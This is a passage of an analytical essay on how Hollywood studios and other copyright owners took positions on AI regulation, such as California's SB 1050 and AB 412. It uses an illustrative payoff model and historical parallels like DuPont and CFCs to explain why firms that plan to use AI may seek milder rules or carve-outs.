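By June the bill had moved far in that direction. Whoever created the advertisement and caused its publication now had to make the disclosure. A broadcaster or streaming service had to act only after receiving a court order that found a violation, and then only as far as was commercially reasonable and technically feasible. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1050 (Ashby)* (2026) lists the MPA as "oppose unless amended", whereas the Senate committee had listed it as opposed in April.

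A coalition led by TechNet still asked for further changes. It wanted disclosure required only where a synthetic performer was likely to deceive a reasonable consumer about something material. It also wanted 30 days to correct mistakes, an end to private lawsuits and a $25,000 cap on penalties. It warned of "label fatigue", arguing that people stop noticing labels if they see them everywhere. That argument would apply equally to labels on films.

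The Senate passed the bill 38 to 0, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in mid-September 2026. By then the main complaint came from the advertising industry, which said the law "places severe burdens on ordinary commercial speech", according to MediaPost's *Gov. Newsom Signs Law Requiring Disclosure Of AI-Generated Performers In Ads* (2026).

The studios' 2026 contract with SAG-AFTRA regulates synthetic actors in the films themselves, which SB 1050 does not. The contract allows a synthetic performer only if it brings "significant additional value" to a production. The producer must first notify the union and bargain, and the union can go to arbitration if the two sides do not agree. So the studios have accepted limits on their own use of AI, but in a contract they can renegotiate every few years.

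### AB 412 and who it covered

AB 412, which Bauer-Kahan introduced in February 2025, was the bill closest to the studios' traditional interests because it would have helped copyright owners enforce their rights. GovBuddy's bill-tracking page, *AB 412*, reproduces the last text, dated 30 June 2026.

Under that text, a developer would have to let copyright owners ask about their works through its website. An owner would prove their identity and give the works' registration numbers, but would not have to supply a copy good enough to train on. Within 30 days the developer would have to search its training data and send the owner a list of any works it found. The search would have to catch versions that had been cropped, resized or converted to another file format. Each day's delay would count as a separate violation, and the owner could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever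 was greater. The bill would cover only sound recordings from before February 1972 and works in the Copyright Office's records.

Bauer-Kahan described the bill as purely a transparency measure. At a hearing that CalMatters transcribed, the assembly member said that it did not make developers pay, change copyright law, or decide whether or how they could train models.

The text became much milder over sixteen months:

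| Provision | March 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records | Every registered work used in training, with its owner | Only the requests that owners send |
| Time to send an owner the list | 7 days | 30 days |
| Chance to fix a violation before a lawsuit | None | 30 days |
| Models trained only on the developer's own works | Covered | Exempt |
| Models trained only on works licensed for training | Covered | Exempt |
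| Models trained only on free public datasets | Covered | Exempt |

For part of that time the bill relied on "approximate fingerprints", short codes computed from files. Similar files have similar fingerprints, so a copyright owner could send the code instead of the work. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago who supported the bill, told the Assembly privacy committee that computing fingerprints would be a negligible one-time cost because it takes only one pass through the data. Industry opponents answered that developers clean, split and convert their data before training, so a fingerprint might not match what the model learned from. They also said that nobody has a reliable, machine-readable database of copyright owners. In June 2026 Bauer-Kahan agreed to drop the technical requirements and the duty to keep an inventory, according to the Senate privacy committee.

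The exemptions for owned and licensed works, which resemble the MPA's 2023 request, may protect studios less than they seem to, because each applies only to a model trained "exclusively" on the material it names. A studio that bought a general video model and trained it further on its own films would probably not qualify, because the general model's training had already included other people's works. Under a literal reading, even a model trained on both a studio's own films and licensed ones would fit neither exemption, though a court might well read the two together. The Consumer Technology Association raised a related problem in opposing the bill, saying that the burden would grow if the rule applied to internal tools and small changes to existing models, which it thought copyright transparency laws were never meant to cover.

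### Who took sides on AB 412

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the bill's supporters and opponents for its hearing on 23 June 2026. The sponsors were SAG-AFTRA, the Concept Art Association and the National Association of Voice Actors. The Writers Guild of America West, the Art Directors Guild, other unions and more than 23,000 individuals also supported it. The opponents included TechNet, the Business Software Alliance, the California Chamber of Commerce and more than thirty other organisations. Some opponents came from outside industry, including Creative Commons, Public Knowledge and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online.

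The MPA was on neither list, nor on those for the Assembly privacy committee in March 2025 and the Senate privacy committee in early June 2026. CalMatters has no record of MPA testimony on AB 412 in spring 2025, when two Assembly committees voted on it, although MPA lobbyists did testify that summer on SB 683 and another bill. Many of the writers, artists and actors who work on the studios' films wanted AB 412, but the studios' trade group left it alone.

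At least one MPA member, Amazon, also belongs to a group that opposed the bill, the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Amazon is in the MPA through its studio. When legislators held a hearing on AI and copyright at Stanford late in 2025, they invited Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Only OpenAI came, according to Politico's *Hollywood's AI copyright frustrations boil over*.

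Video game publishers are perhaps the best comparison, since they also own valuable works and build their own software. Their trade group, the Entertainment Software Association, opposed the March 2025 version, which had no exemption for owned or licensed works. By June 2026 the text included the exemptions, and the association was no longer on the list of opponents. The exemptions may have satisfied it, or it may not have written again.

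A trade group may take a public position on an AI bill even when it represents owners of works and also has an interest in AI. The Digital Media Licensing Association, which represents image-licensing companies and has AI developers among its members, backed AB 412 in its letter *Support AB 412* (2025).

The studios also had less to gain from AB 412 than illustrators did. A copyright owner who sues has to show that the defendant copied the work. Without direct evidence, the owner can show that the defendant had access to it, for example because it is widely known. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that an artist whose work is little known can find out whether it was copied only through an expensive lawsuit. A studio can afford the lawsuit and could easily show that a film like *Star Wars* is widely known. This would be reason enough for the MPA to ignore the bill even if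 its members had no AI plans.

### How AB 412 ended

The Assembly passed the bill by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025. Bauer-Kahan cancelled its first Senate hearing that July and held the bill over to 2026. In *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Mullin (2025) welcomed the delay as a victory for small developers and the open web.

AB 412 still faced legal doubts. At the Stanford hearing, the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson said half a dozen colleagues she had consulted thought a court would probably strike the bill down, because federal copyright law limits what states can do. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff thought the Copyright Act's express ban on state rights equivalent to copyright did not apply, since AB 412 neither stopped training nor required payment for it. But they could not say whether a court would find that the bill interfered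 with the Act's purposes.

In June 2026 the Senate Judiciary Committee nevertheless approved the bill by 12 votes to none. It then went to the Appropriations Committee, which screens bills for their cost to the state, although the bill's official summary had marked it as not needing fiscal review. On 3 August the committee moved it to the "suspense file", where it holds bills to decide together later. On 13 August it held the bill "under submission", according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, which lists no vote on that decision. The bill died when the two-year session ended without further action, so anyone who wants the rule will have to introduce a new bill.

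### Lawsuits, licences and the ByteDance agreement

The studios were much more outspoken in court. On 11 June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, the image-generator company, in federal court in Los Angeles. They relied heavily on images it generated, showing that short prompts produced recognisable pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek. Warner Bros. Discovery also sued Midjourney that September, and in the same month the three companies jointly sued MiniMax, the Chinese company behind the video generator Hailuo.

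These suits did not depend on a new statute. US copyright law already allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringes. A plaintiff who can point to infringing outputs does not need to win the argument about whether training is fair use. The court that ruled for Anthropic on training in 2025 left claims about outputs open.

Lionsgate, which is not an MPA member, agreed in September 2024 that the video company Runway would build it a custom model based on its film and television library. The word "exclusively" in AB 412 matters for arrangements like this one.

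When OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 in autumn 2025, copyright owners had to opt out if they didn't want their characters to appear, and the MPA objected. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff took the same view in a footnote, writing that the Copyright Act has no "it's not infringement if you didn't tell me not to" exception. On 11 December, Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year licence that would let Sora users make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and *Star Wars* characters, but not with the actors' faces or voices. Disney would also invest $1 billion in OpenAI and use its technology to build products and tools.

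Within six months, Disney had sued one AI company over its characters and licensed them to another. The two moves are consistent because the threat of a lawsuit makes a licence worth buying. A statute that declared training legal would weaken that threat, and one that set a fixed price would stop the studios from negotiating their own. Existing law, under which the outcome of a lawsuit is uncertain, lets them both sue and license.

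The dispute with the Chinese company ByteDance also began with a threat, a cease-and-desist letter that the MPA sent in February 2026 over the video generator Seedance 2.0. An agreement with ByteDance followed six months later, in August, whereas AB 412 had spent eighteen months in the California legislature when it died that same month.

### The White House framework

The White House's framework for AI legislation, published on 20 March 2026, gave the studios much of what they had asked for on copyright. It left the courts to decide how copyright applies to AI training and proposed no statutory exception for training.

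The White House's position on digital replicas is even closer to the MPA's. The White House suggested that Congress consider protecting people against unauthorised AI copies of their voice or likeness, with clear exceptions for parody, satire, news and other expressive works that the First Amendment protects. The MPA had asked for the same protection and exceptions in 2024.

The framework also suggested that Congress might let copyright owners negotiate payment from AI companies collectively without breaking antitrust law. Such a law would not settle whether a developer needs a licence. Collective negotiation would help small owners more than Disney, which can negotiate alone. But the law would not force anyone to license, so it would avoid the compulsory scheme that the MPA opposes.

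The studios got less of what they wanted on the underlying question. The White House sided with the developers, though its opinion did not bind judges. Six months later, the administration, which had asked Congress to stay out of the dispute, entered it on the developers' side when the Justice Department filed a brief in the OpenAI case.

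## Why would a company that plans to use a technology want milder rules for it?

The film studios wanted record-keeping rules for AI developers and an exemption for studios that train on their own films. A company can want both because a strict rule may earn it more licence fees, or more sales by raising its rivals' costs, but also costs it money to follow. That cost grows as the company uses the technology more.

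A company that hardly uses AI can therefore support a strict rule at almost no cost. The more AI it plans to use, the more the rule would cost it, and once that cost exceeds the gain, the company is better off without the rule.

### A worked example

Let *s* be the strictness of a proposed AI rule, from 0 for no new rule to 1 for the strictest version on offer. Let *u* be the share of its output that a company expects to make with AI. Suppose that the rule changes the company's profit, in millions of dollars a year, by

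payoff = 10*s* − 20*us*

These numbers are invented. The 10*s* stands for licence fees and the advantage over rivals. The 20*us* stands for the company's own costs under the rule, such as buying licences, keeping records and adding labels.

If the company expects to make 20% of its output with AI, its payoff is 10*s* − 4*s* = 6*s*, and it wants the strictest rule it can get. If it expects to make 70% with AI, its payoff is 10*s* − 14*s* = −4*s*, and it opposes the rule. Its position changes at *u* = 0.5, where the gain and the cost are equal.

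A carve-out lowers the cost. Suppose that the rule exempts most of the company's own uses, so that 20*us* becomes 2*us*:

| Share of output made with AI | Payoff from the rule | Payoff with a carve-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6*s* | 9.6*s* |
| 0.5 | 0 | 9*s* |
| 0.7 | −4*s* | 8.6*s* |

With the carve-out, even a company that made everything with AI would gain 8*s* and support the rule.

The turning point also depends on what the company owns. If the gain were 16*s* instead of 10*s*, the company would support the rule until *u* reached 0.8. An owner of valuable films or databases can use a lot of AI and still want strict rules, which may be why Thomson Reuters kept suing over AI training while it built its own AI products.

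A company's position on a rule depends more on how much it expects to use AI than on how much it uses AI now, because a rule passed today will probably still apply in several years. A company that has barely started to use AI may therefore object to a rule.

In this example a company wants either the strictest rule or none, whereas the studios asked for something in between. Their position makes sense if each further step of a rule costs more than the last. Keeping records, for instance, costs less than getting permission for every work. If the cost were 20*us*² instead of 20*us*, the best strictness for the company would be 1/(4*u*), up to the maximum of 1. A company at *u* = 0.2 would still want the strictest rule, and one at *u* = 0.7 would want a strictness of about 0.36.

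### Where the gain comes from

Economists have studied how companies gain from strict rules for decades. Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Industries ask the state for subsidies, limits on new competitors, fixed prices and rules against substitutes. Butter producers, for example, want to suppress margarine. Industries often prefer such rules to cash subsidies because new companies could enter the industry and claim a share of the cash.

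Stigler's claim is too broad, and a ProMarket essay on his article's fiftieth anniversary lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman defends the milder claim that a rule can make people safer and still favour large companies, because they can bear its fixed costs more easily than small ones. His examples are US testing requirements for new drugs and the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms, which led many smaller banks to close or sell.

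*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) works out when a large company with many small rivals gains from a rule that raises its own costs. The rule also raises the rivals' costs, so they produce less and the market price goes up. The large company gains if the price rises by more than its average cost does.

The price rises by only a fraction of the increase in the rivals' marginal cost, which is the cost of making one more unit. That fraction is

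(1 − σ)*e*ₛ / [(1 − σ)*e*ₛ + *e*]

Here σ is the large company's market share. When the price rises by 1%, rivals increase their output by *e*ₛ percent and buyers cut their purchases by *e* percent.

Suppose a studio has half the market, *e*ₛ is 2 and *e* is 1, so the fraction is one half. Its rivals make everything with AI, and a new rule adds $10 to the cost of each unit made that way. The price rises by $5. If the studio makes 20% of its output with AI, its average cost rises by $2, so it gains $3 per unit. If it makes 70% with AI, its average cost rises by $7, so it loses $2 per unit. It breaks even at 50%. I chose these numbers to match the simpler example, but the reasoning holds for others.

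A company that relies heavily on a technology can also gain from strict rules on the alternative to it. Salop and Scheffman cite an analysis of an industry-wide wage contract that raised costs more for small firms, which relied on labour, than for the dominant firms, which relied on machinery. By the same logic, a company that has automated most of its work might not mind strict rules on how its competitors employ people.

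### Where the cost comes from

The closest parallel to the AI case comes from research on trade. Milner (1987), in *Resisting the protectionist temptation*, asked why the United States and France stayed fairly open to imports in the 1970s despite economic trouble. Milner's answer was that many companies had come to depend on exports, foreign factories and trade between their own branches, and they opposed protection because it was very costly for them. Companies in both countries reacted in much the same way, which makes it less likely that one country's politics explains the result.

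The companies Milner studied resemble incumbents that adopt AI, because both have a stake in what a strict rule would restrict. In both cases, companies in the same industry can disagree if some have a larger stake than others. But exporters may also fear that other countries will retaliate, and companies that use AI have no obvious equivalent to that fear.

Stigler's article contains an early statistical test of the same idea. In the early 1930s every American state limited the weight of trucks. Railways wanted low limits because trucks competed with them, while farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. Stigler found that limits were higher in states where farms had more trucks, where railways mostly carried goods over long distances (which trucks could not yet do well), and where the roads were better. For each extra 100 trucks per 1,000 farm workers, the limit for four-wheel trucks was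 about 3,400 pounds higher.

These three factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks, but only a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Stigler also inferred what farmers wanted from the rules states adopted, not from what farmers had asked for. So the test supports the idea that owning a technology goes with milder rules on it, but it can't show that any group changed its mind.

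Yandle's 1983 article *Bootleggers and Baptists* dealt directly with changes of position. Yandle was then executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US competition law. The title refers to laws that close bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists support these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, support them because the closures remove their competition.

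Yandle argued that such coalitions are stable, but that new technology can break them. His example was AT&T, the telephone monopoly. Regulation protected it from competitors but kept it out of some other businesses. Microwave, satellite and computer technology then let competitors in, so the protection was worth less. The forbidden businesses also came to offer more growth than telephones. AT&T had less reason to defend the old rules because they kept it from using technology it wanted to use.

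### What the example leaves out

The formula compares a new rule with no rule at all, but companies already have legal rights. A studio that can afford to sue gains only what a new statute would add to a lawsuit. An outsider who sees only the studio's position on the statute can't tell whether it reflects a small gain or a high cost.

Companies also have to act before anyone knows how useful the technology will be, and they may get their own future use badly wrong.

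The formula also leaves out politics. Callander (2025) argues in *Regulating AI* that an industry gains political power as its market grows, and that the earliest companies may lobby for technical standards that suit their own approach. On this view, a company's position depends partly on whether it expects to help write the rule. An incumbent with good lobbyists might support a strict rule because it expects to win an exemption.

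Finally, people in companies may believe what they say about a rule. Yandle himself later called the bootlegger idea a "perhaps novel but crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

### What the explanation predicts

If expected use drives these positions, companies should ask for carve-outs before they oppose a rule outright. In the example, a company at *u* = 0.2 supports the rule, but a carve-out would raise its payoff from 6*s* to 9.6*s*, so it has a reason to ask for one long before it reaches the turning point. If companies regularly went straight from support to opposition when they could have had a carve-out, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

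Lobbyists ask for exemptions from almost everything, so a request for one is weak evidence that a company's AI plans shaped its position. The evidence is stronger when the exemption matches how the company plans to use AI, as the studios' request on training records did.

Trade associations can be expected to say less about AI regulation when their members plan to use different amounts of AI. Suppose an association has two members, one at *u* = 0.2 and one at *u* = 0.7. The strictest rule would be worth $6 million a year to one and cost the other $4 million. Together they would gain $2 million, but the member that gained would have to compensate the other. Associations rarely have a way to arrange that, so they can ask for a carve-out, which suits both members, or say nothing.

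*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) helps explain which members of a trade association get their way. Olson pointed out that companies with a common interest don't automatically act on it, because each benefits from the lobbying whether or not it contributes. Industries with few companies manage better, since one company's share of the gain may be large enough to justify the expense. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. According to a political scientist Olson quotes, a handful of members paid nearly 50% of the costs in almost half of all trade associations. A member that pays so much can probably stop its association from taking a position against the member's interests.

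A company with a large stake in a bill can lobby alone. So if a trade association is silent because its members disagree, some of them should be lobbying under their own names, perhaps on opposite sides. If none of them lobbies, they more likely didn't care much about the bill. The MPA's silence about AB 412 could mean that its members were divided or that the studios had little to gain, and checking whether individual studios lobbied on the bill would help show which.

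Companies that use AI are likely to keep favoring strict rules for their suppliers and foreign rivals. A duty on a developer raises a deployer's costs only through the price of the model. If developers passed on a quarter of their costs, the deployer's cost in the example would fall from 20*us* to 5*us*, and a company at *u* = 0.7 would gain 6.5*s* from the rule. If developers passed on all of their costs, the deployer's cost would still be 20*us*. A rule that affects only a foreign competitor costs the deployer nothing unless the deployer buys from that competitor.

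Companies that use AI have another reason to want rules on their suppliers. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards monopoly, because training costs a lot and each further use costs very little. A few developers could then extend their power into their customers' businesses. Vipra and Korinek suggest regulating such developers somewhat like utilities, with standards for quality, disclosure and equal access. A bank or studio that relies on one developer's model might well support such rules.

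Milner's work describes a similar pattern. In the 1980s some American companies with international ties supported strict action against Japan, but many of them wanted free trade for themselves and cared more about opening the Japanese market than closing the American one.

Employers and workers are also likely to want different rules. A studio can keep the savings if AI makes a film cheaper. A performer or illustrator whom AI replaces gets none of those savings, so they lose little from a strict rule, which may protect their income. Yandle noted that industry and labour both want protection from technological change, and Stigler mentions building unions that used building codes to keep out labour-saving materials. An employer that decides to use the technology no longer wants that protection, but the union still does. Some workers, such as visual-effects artists, may use AI heavily themselves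 and side with their employers.

### The studios and the video recorder

The video recorder is a poor test, though it is the obvious precedent for Hollywood. While Universal's suit against Sony was pending, Congress had bills both for and against home taping. According to Pamela Samuelson's lecture in Silicon Flatirons, when a sponsor wanted to discuss one of these bills, other members would walk out so that too few remained to hold the meeting.

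After Universal lost its lawsuit in 1984, the studios made a great deal of money from films on cassette. If they had won, fewer households might have bought the machines that played those cassettes. But most of this income came after the lawsuit, so it can't explain what the studios wanted when they sued. The case is better evidence that a company can misjudge its own interest in a new technology.

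Samuelson recounts that the computer industry successfully lobbied to exclude hard drives from the 1992 law on digital audio tape, and that technology then bypassed the law. Computer makers had no history of asking for strict copyright, so they did not change their position. But the exemption, for a technology that seemed marginal at the time, left the law with little to regulate.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

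DuPont moved in the opposite direction, from resisting a strict rule to supporting one. It was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which protects the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont asked governments to wait for better science. In 1980, when the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to extend its limits on CFCs, DuPont helped organise an industry alliance against the proposal. In 1986 it accepted international limits, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs.

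Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change to DuPont's commercial plans. CFCs had become a low-margin business. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. But customers wouldn't pay that much while they could still buy CFCs, so only governments could create the market. Because DuPont expected to depend less on CFCs, a rule restricting them would cost it less.

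Other details match the predictions. DuPont waited for the industry alliance to announce its new policy before revealing its own. It preferred a treaty to stricter American rules, and wanted assurances that the treaty would not give European producers an advantage. In 1991 it encouraged the Environmental Protection Agency to phase out CFCs faster. At about the same time it was defending HCFCs, substitutes that do less damage to the ozone layer, against equally strict rules, because it planned to meet as much as 40% of future CFC demand with them.

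Historians dispute an important part of this story. Ted Parson, who wrote a history of ozone policy, gave a different order of events in Grist's *No, ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). DuPont had largely stopped researching substitutes by about 1981. In 1986 it and other American producers accepted something like a freeze on emissions, then protested loudly when the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty, required 50% cuts. The breakthroughs that made the substitutes practical started in early 1988, and the threat of regulation drove the research.

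Parson also rejects the claim that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough and that the US government used the treaty to exploit it. Parson traces this claim to a 1993 journal article based on interviews with executives at a British competitor. Maxwell very probably co-wrote that article, since Maxwell and Briscoe list a paper on the British response in the same journal and year. But Maxwell and Briscoe's own argument doesn't depend on a secret breakthrough. They say only that DuPont had made limited progress and that European companies suspected it had made more.

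The two accounts agree that DuPont accepted a cap in 1986 and resisted deep cuts, but they disagree about how far its plans for substitutes explain this. If Parson is right, DuPont's expectation of regulation shaped those plans at least as much as the plans led it to support regulation. Similarly, a company may choose its AI projects partly by guessing what the law will allow. DuPont's plans more easily explain its lobbying in 1991, because the substitutes existed by then.

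In *Du Pont's position on CFCs*, a DuPont executive attributed its changing position to the best available scientific information. The company's 1988 announcement came within days of a major scientific report on ozone loss, which partly supports this explanation. But the report also made stricter regulation more likely, so DuPont had a commercial reason to act as well.

### Power companies and carbon rules

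A price on carbon emissions should appeal to a power company that emits little. If coal and gas plants set the market price of electricity, a carbon price raises it, and a company that runs nuclear plants collects the increase while paying almost nothing for emissions. Exelon, which ran the largest group of nuclear plants in the United States, left the US Chamber of Commerce in 2009 because the Chamber opposed climate legislation. One would also expect departures like this when an association takes a side on a rule that affects its members very differently.

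According to Wikipedia's *Bootleggers and Baptists*, Yandle and Buck argue that environmental groups gave moral support to the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, while some companies and countries worked behind the scenes for an advantage over their rivals. However, carbon rules are a weaker parallel to AI than DuPont's case. A nuclear operator that supports a carbon price has usually had low emissions for decades, so its support shows that a company's stake affects its position, but not that a new plan changes that position.

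## Did record labels, publishers, image libraries and software firms also soften?

The film studios told the Copyright Office in 2023 that copyright law could stay as it was, and trade groups for record companies, music publishers and image libraries gave much the same answer. Because copyright owners in quite different businesses took this position, the studios' own use of AI probably explains less of it than it seems to.

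The groups differed far more over the rules they wanted outside copyright law, and over how they expected to use AI.

| Group | New copyright law in 2023? | Other rules requested | Own interest in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film studios | No | Records for public systems trained on unlicensed works | Visual effects and editing |
| Record companies | Not yet | Training records, subpoenas, a voice and likeness right | Production tools, voice models, licensing |
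| Music publishers | Not yet | Training records, transparency, labels | Tools that assist human creators |
| Image libraries | Not yet | Training records and disclosure | Selling training data, building image generators |
| Authors Guild | Yes, including a right over style | Public disclosure, labels | Mostly fear of replacement |
| IAC (Barry Diller) | Yes | Payment for publishers' content | Already adopting AI tools |

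### What the music industry asked for

In *Comments of the American Association of Independent Music and Recording Industry Association* (2023), the trade groups for independent labels and for the recording industry as a whole wrote that existing copyright law was generally sufficient. But a copyright owner who can't find out what an AI developer trained on often can't use that law, so the groups asked Congress for three new laws outside copyright.

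One proposal would give people nationwide a right over their voice and likeness. The record companies wanted it to be a "floor" that states could go beyond, whereas the MPA wanted federal law to override state laws on replicas in films. Another would require developers to keep detailed records of what they train on and what users type in, and would penalize those that don't.

The last was a new kind of subpoena, loosely modelled on one in existing copyright law:

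1. A copyright owner tells a federal court clerk that it believes in good faith that a developer used its works without permission.
2. The clerk issues a subpoena, and the developer has to identify which of the owner's works it copied in training.
3. If the developer refuses, or can't answer because it kept no records, the law presumes that it copied the works.
4. The time limit for suing stops running until the developer has either complied or failed to.

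The presumption would only be strong enough to support filing a lawsuit, and the developer could still argue fair use. But developers would no longer benefit from keeping no records. RIAA (2024) repeated the proposal to the Copyright Office the following April. California's AB 412 later addressed the same problem without involving a court clerk.

The two groups also said that Congress might one day need to give owners an exclusive right to "ingest" a work into an AI model, depending on how training methods change. Universal Music Group had proposed a similar right straight away, and the MPA had declined to endorse it.

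The National Music Publishers' Association (2023), whose members own songs rather than recordings, called new legislation on infringement "premature" but wanted laws on record-keeping, transparency and labelling immediately. It argued that too little protection could do creators irreparable harm, while too much would only put "speed bumps" in the way of developers. To support slowing down, it cited the March 2023 open letter that asked AI labs to pause for six months.

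### Why the record companies wanted more than the studios

The record companies already used AI. They told the Copyright Office that producers generate drum tracks and chord progressions with software, and that an artist at one member company had released a single in six languages on the same day, using a model trained on recordings of his own voice. They still asked for stricter rules than the studios did, which suggests that using AI is not enough to make an industry ask for milder ones.

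Copyright law gives record labels a reason to ask for more protection. Copyright in a sound recording covers only the recorded sounds, so anyone may make a new recording that imitates the old one, however closely. A film studio can show a court a generated picture of Darth Vader, but a record label has a weaker claim against a generated song in a famous singer's style. A2IM and RIAA argued that the freedom to imitate covers only people who make their own separate recordings, and that a model built from existing recordings is "essentially remixing" them. Courts had rejected similar defenses for compressed and simulated copies of recordings, but generative AI is a harder case, so a right over voices would be valuable to the industry.

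Record companies can also lose money to AI music that few people like. They complained that AI tracks divert streaming royalties from human artists, and that some people upload such tracks and use bots to stream them. Boomy, an AI music company, claimed in 2023 that its users had made 14.4 million songs, or almost 14% of the world's recorded music. Judge Chhabria's 2025 theory of market dilution was about the same kind of harm.

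A2IM and RIAA were also confident that they could sell licences. American recorded music revenue fell from $14.6 billion in 1999 to about $7 billion ten years later, which they blame mainly on piracy, and recovered as the companies licensed streaming services. In the first half of 2023, voluntary licences brought in 94% of revenue. The industry has also long dealt with compulsory licences, which it says pay below the market rate, and it asked Congress not to create one for AI. A rule that required AI developers to get licences would therefore be worth a lot to these companies, and would cost them little if the developers of the AI tools they planned to use had already paid for their training data.

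### Authors, book publishers and Barry Diller

The Authors Guild asked for much more than the companies did. It wanted consent and payment for all training on copyrighted works, conspicuous labels on AI output, the right over recognisable styles that the MPA opposed, and an antitrust exemption so that authors could negotiate fees together. It also asked the government to refuse copyright for AI output.

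In the Guild's own survey, 70% of authors believed that publishers would replace human writers with AI, so authors were partly asking for protection against their publishers' AI plans. This fits the expectation that workers stay strict when their employers may not, though almost any theory would predict that authors with no AI plans want strict rules.

Book publishers directed their complaints at developers. The Association of American Publishers declared its "forceful opposition" to claims by some technology companies and their investors in its *Reply Comments* (2023). The Copyright Alliance (2023), an umbrella group for copyright owners, argued in its reply that developers are wrong to limit the fair use analysis to training. It said courts should also consider the model's output, because that output serves the same purpose as the works the model learned from. The Justice Department took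 the opposite view in its 2026 brief, but the Third Circuit came close to the Alliance's view when it considered Ross's search engine.

Barry Diller of IAC went furthest. Techdirt reported that he wanted to rule out fair use for AI altogether. According to MediaPost's *Barry Diller Calls Generative AI 'An Unfair Machine That Knows No Bounds'*, he was working with News Corp and Axel Springer, and said the group would "change copyright law if necessary" or go to court.

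Axios' *IAC warns regulators generative AI could wreck the web* (2023) reports that IAC, which was planning to use AI at the time, warned in a filing to the Copyright Office that high-quality content would "wither and die" without protection. In the same filing, the company called generative AI an important advance and said it was embracing AI tools itself.

IAC therefore shows that companies that use AI don't always want mild rules. Its publishing arm, Dotdash Meredith, runs free websites with health and financial advice, and a chatbot can answer many of the same questions without sending anyone to the site. Using AI to produce articles more cheaply is little use to a publisher that loses its readers. IAC also had no tradition of demanding stronger copyright, which, as Techdirt points out, internet companies had usually opposed. If its position changed at all, it became stricter.

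### After the licensing deals

Several of these companies have since made deals with AI developers. In May 2024 Dotdash Meredith licensed its content to OpenAI. In June 2024 the three largest record companies sued the AI music generators Suno and Udio. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both the following month. The settlements came with plans for licensed music services, so Universal and Warner now have a direct stake in AI products.

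A company that sells training licences earns more if the law requires developers to buy them, so in the payoff model a licence deal of this kind raises its gain from a strict rule. Using AI in production raises the cost of that rule. A record company that licenses its catalogue and also uses AI in the studio is subject to both effects, and its position could move either way.

The later record shows little sign that copyright owners softened. On 29 October 2026 the Copyright Alliance filed a brief supporting the copyright owners suing OpenAI, and the headline of its announcement accused generative AI of "stealing" creative works (Copyright Alliance, 2026). Umbrella groups change slowly, and the Alliance's language may hide differences between its members. But owners who had signed licensing deals had little reason to ask it to soften its language, because a ruling that training is fair use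 would make their next licence harder to sell.

### Image libraries: sellers, builders and supporters of disclosure

Image libraries are a better test because they had sold training data and built AI models before they told the Copyright Office what they wanted. Getty Images launched an image generator trained on its own library in September 2023. That December, Getty joined the Authors Guild in arguing that the scale of developers' copying did not excuse it (Moreno, 2023, *Getty, Authors Guild Blast AI Cos.' Lack Of Content Licensing*).

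The Digital Media Licensing Association, the image libraries' trade group, explained the libraries' position in its *DMLA Reply to the USCO Notice of Inquiry* (2023). Shutterstock had partnered with OpenAI and Getty with the chip company Nvidia, and the association gave Adobe's generator, Firefly, as an example of a model built on licensed images. The association did not think new copyright legislation was clearly needed while so many lawsuits were pending, but it said Congress might need to amend the fair use section of the Copyright Act if the courts allowed "massive and systematic copying" as fair use. Unlike the MPA, it made its moderate position conditional on the outcome of the lawsuits.

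Its disclosure demands were strict. It wanted developers to record each work's type and title, the date they copied it, how they used it and whether they kept the copy. They would also have to publish a searchable database of the web addresses they had scraped. If they had taken works without permission, they would have to search their own data and tell the owners, since owners cannot know which of the billions of works in it are theirs.

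That last duty would not fall on a library that trained only on licensed pictures. The image libraries and the studios both asked for a heavy duty on companies that scrape and a lighter one on companies that license. The association also wanted an exemption from any federal right over people's likenesses, so that its members could go on licensing photographs of people without new permission. This exemption protects the ordinary picture business, which predates AI.

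The association's economic argument resembles Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs. The association wrote that if every developer has to pay for licences, no company can get ahead by "incorporating infringing practices into its business model". Such a licensing rule would give a library that already owns or has paid for its training data an advantage over a developer that scrapes. The library's own AI product gives it a further reason to want the rule.

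The Digital Media Licensing Association did not soften, and backed AB 412 in July 2025 even though two judges had by then ruled for developers on training. In a letter to the California Senate, it responded to the objection that nobody could match works against training data. It wrote that companies in its industry had done such matching since 2002, and that one current member, ImageRights, scans websites and online marketplaces for copies of its customers' pictures. A developer could send each image to such a service during training, and owners could later check their own works against the results.

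Some of the association's members might therefore have sold the service that the bill required, until Assembly Member Bauer-Kahan dropped the technical requirements in June 2026. That possible gain doesn't make the letter's technical argument wrong, and matching copies of photographs is easier than matching text that developers have split up and cleaned.

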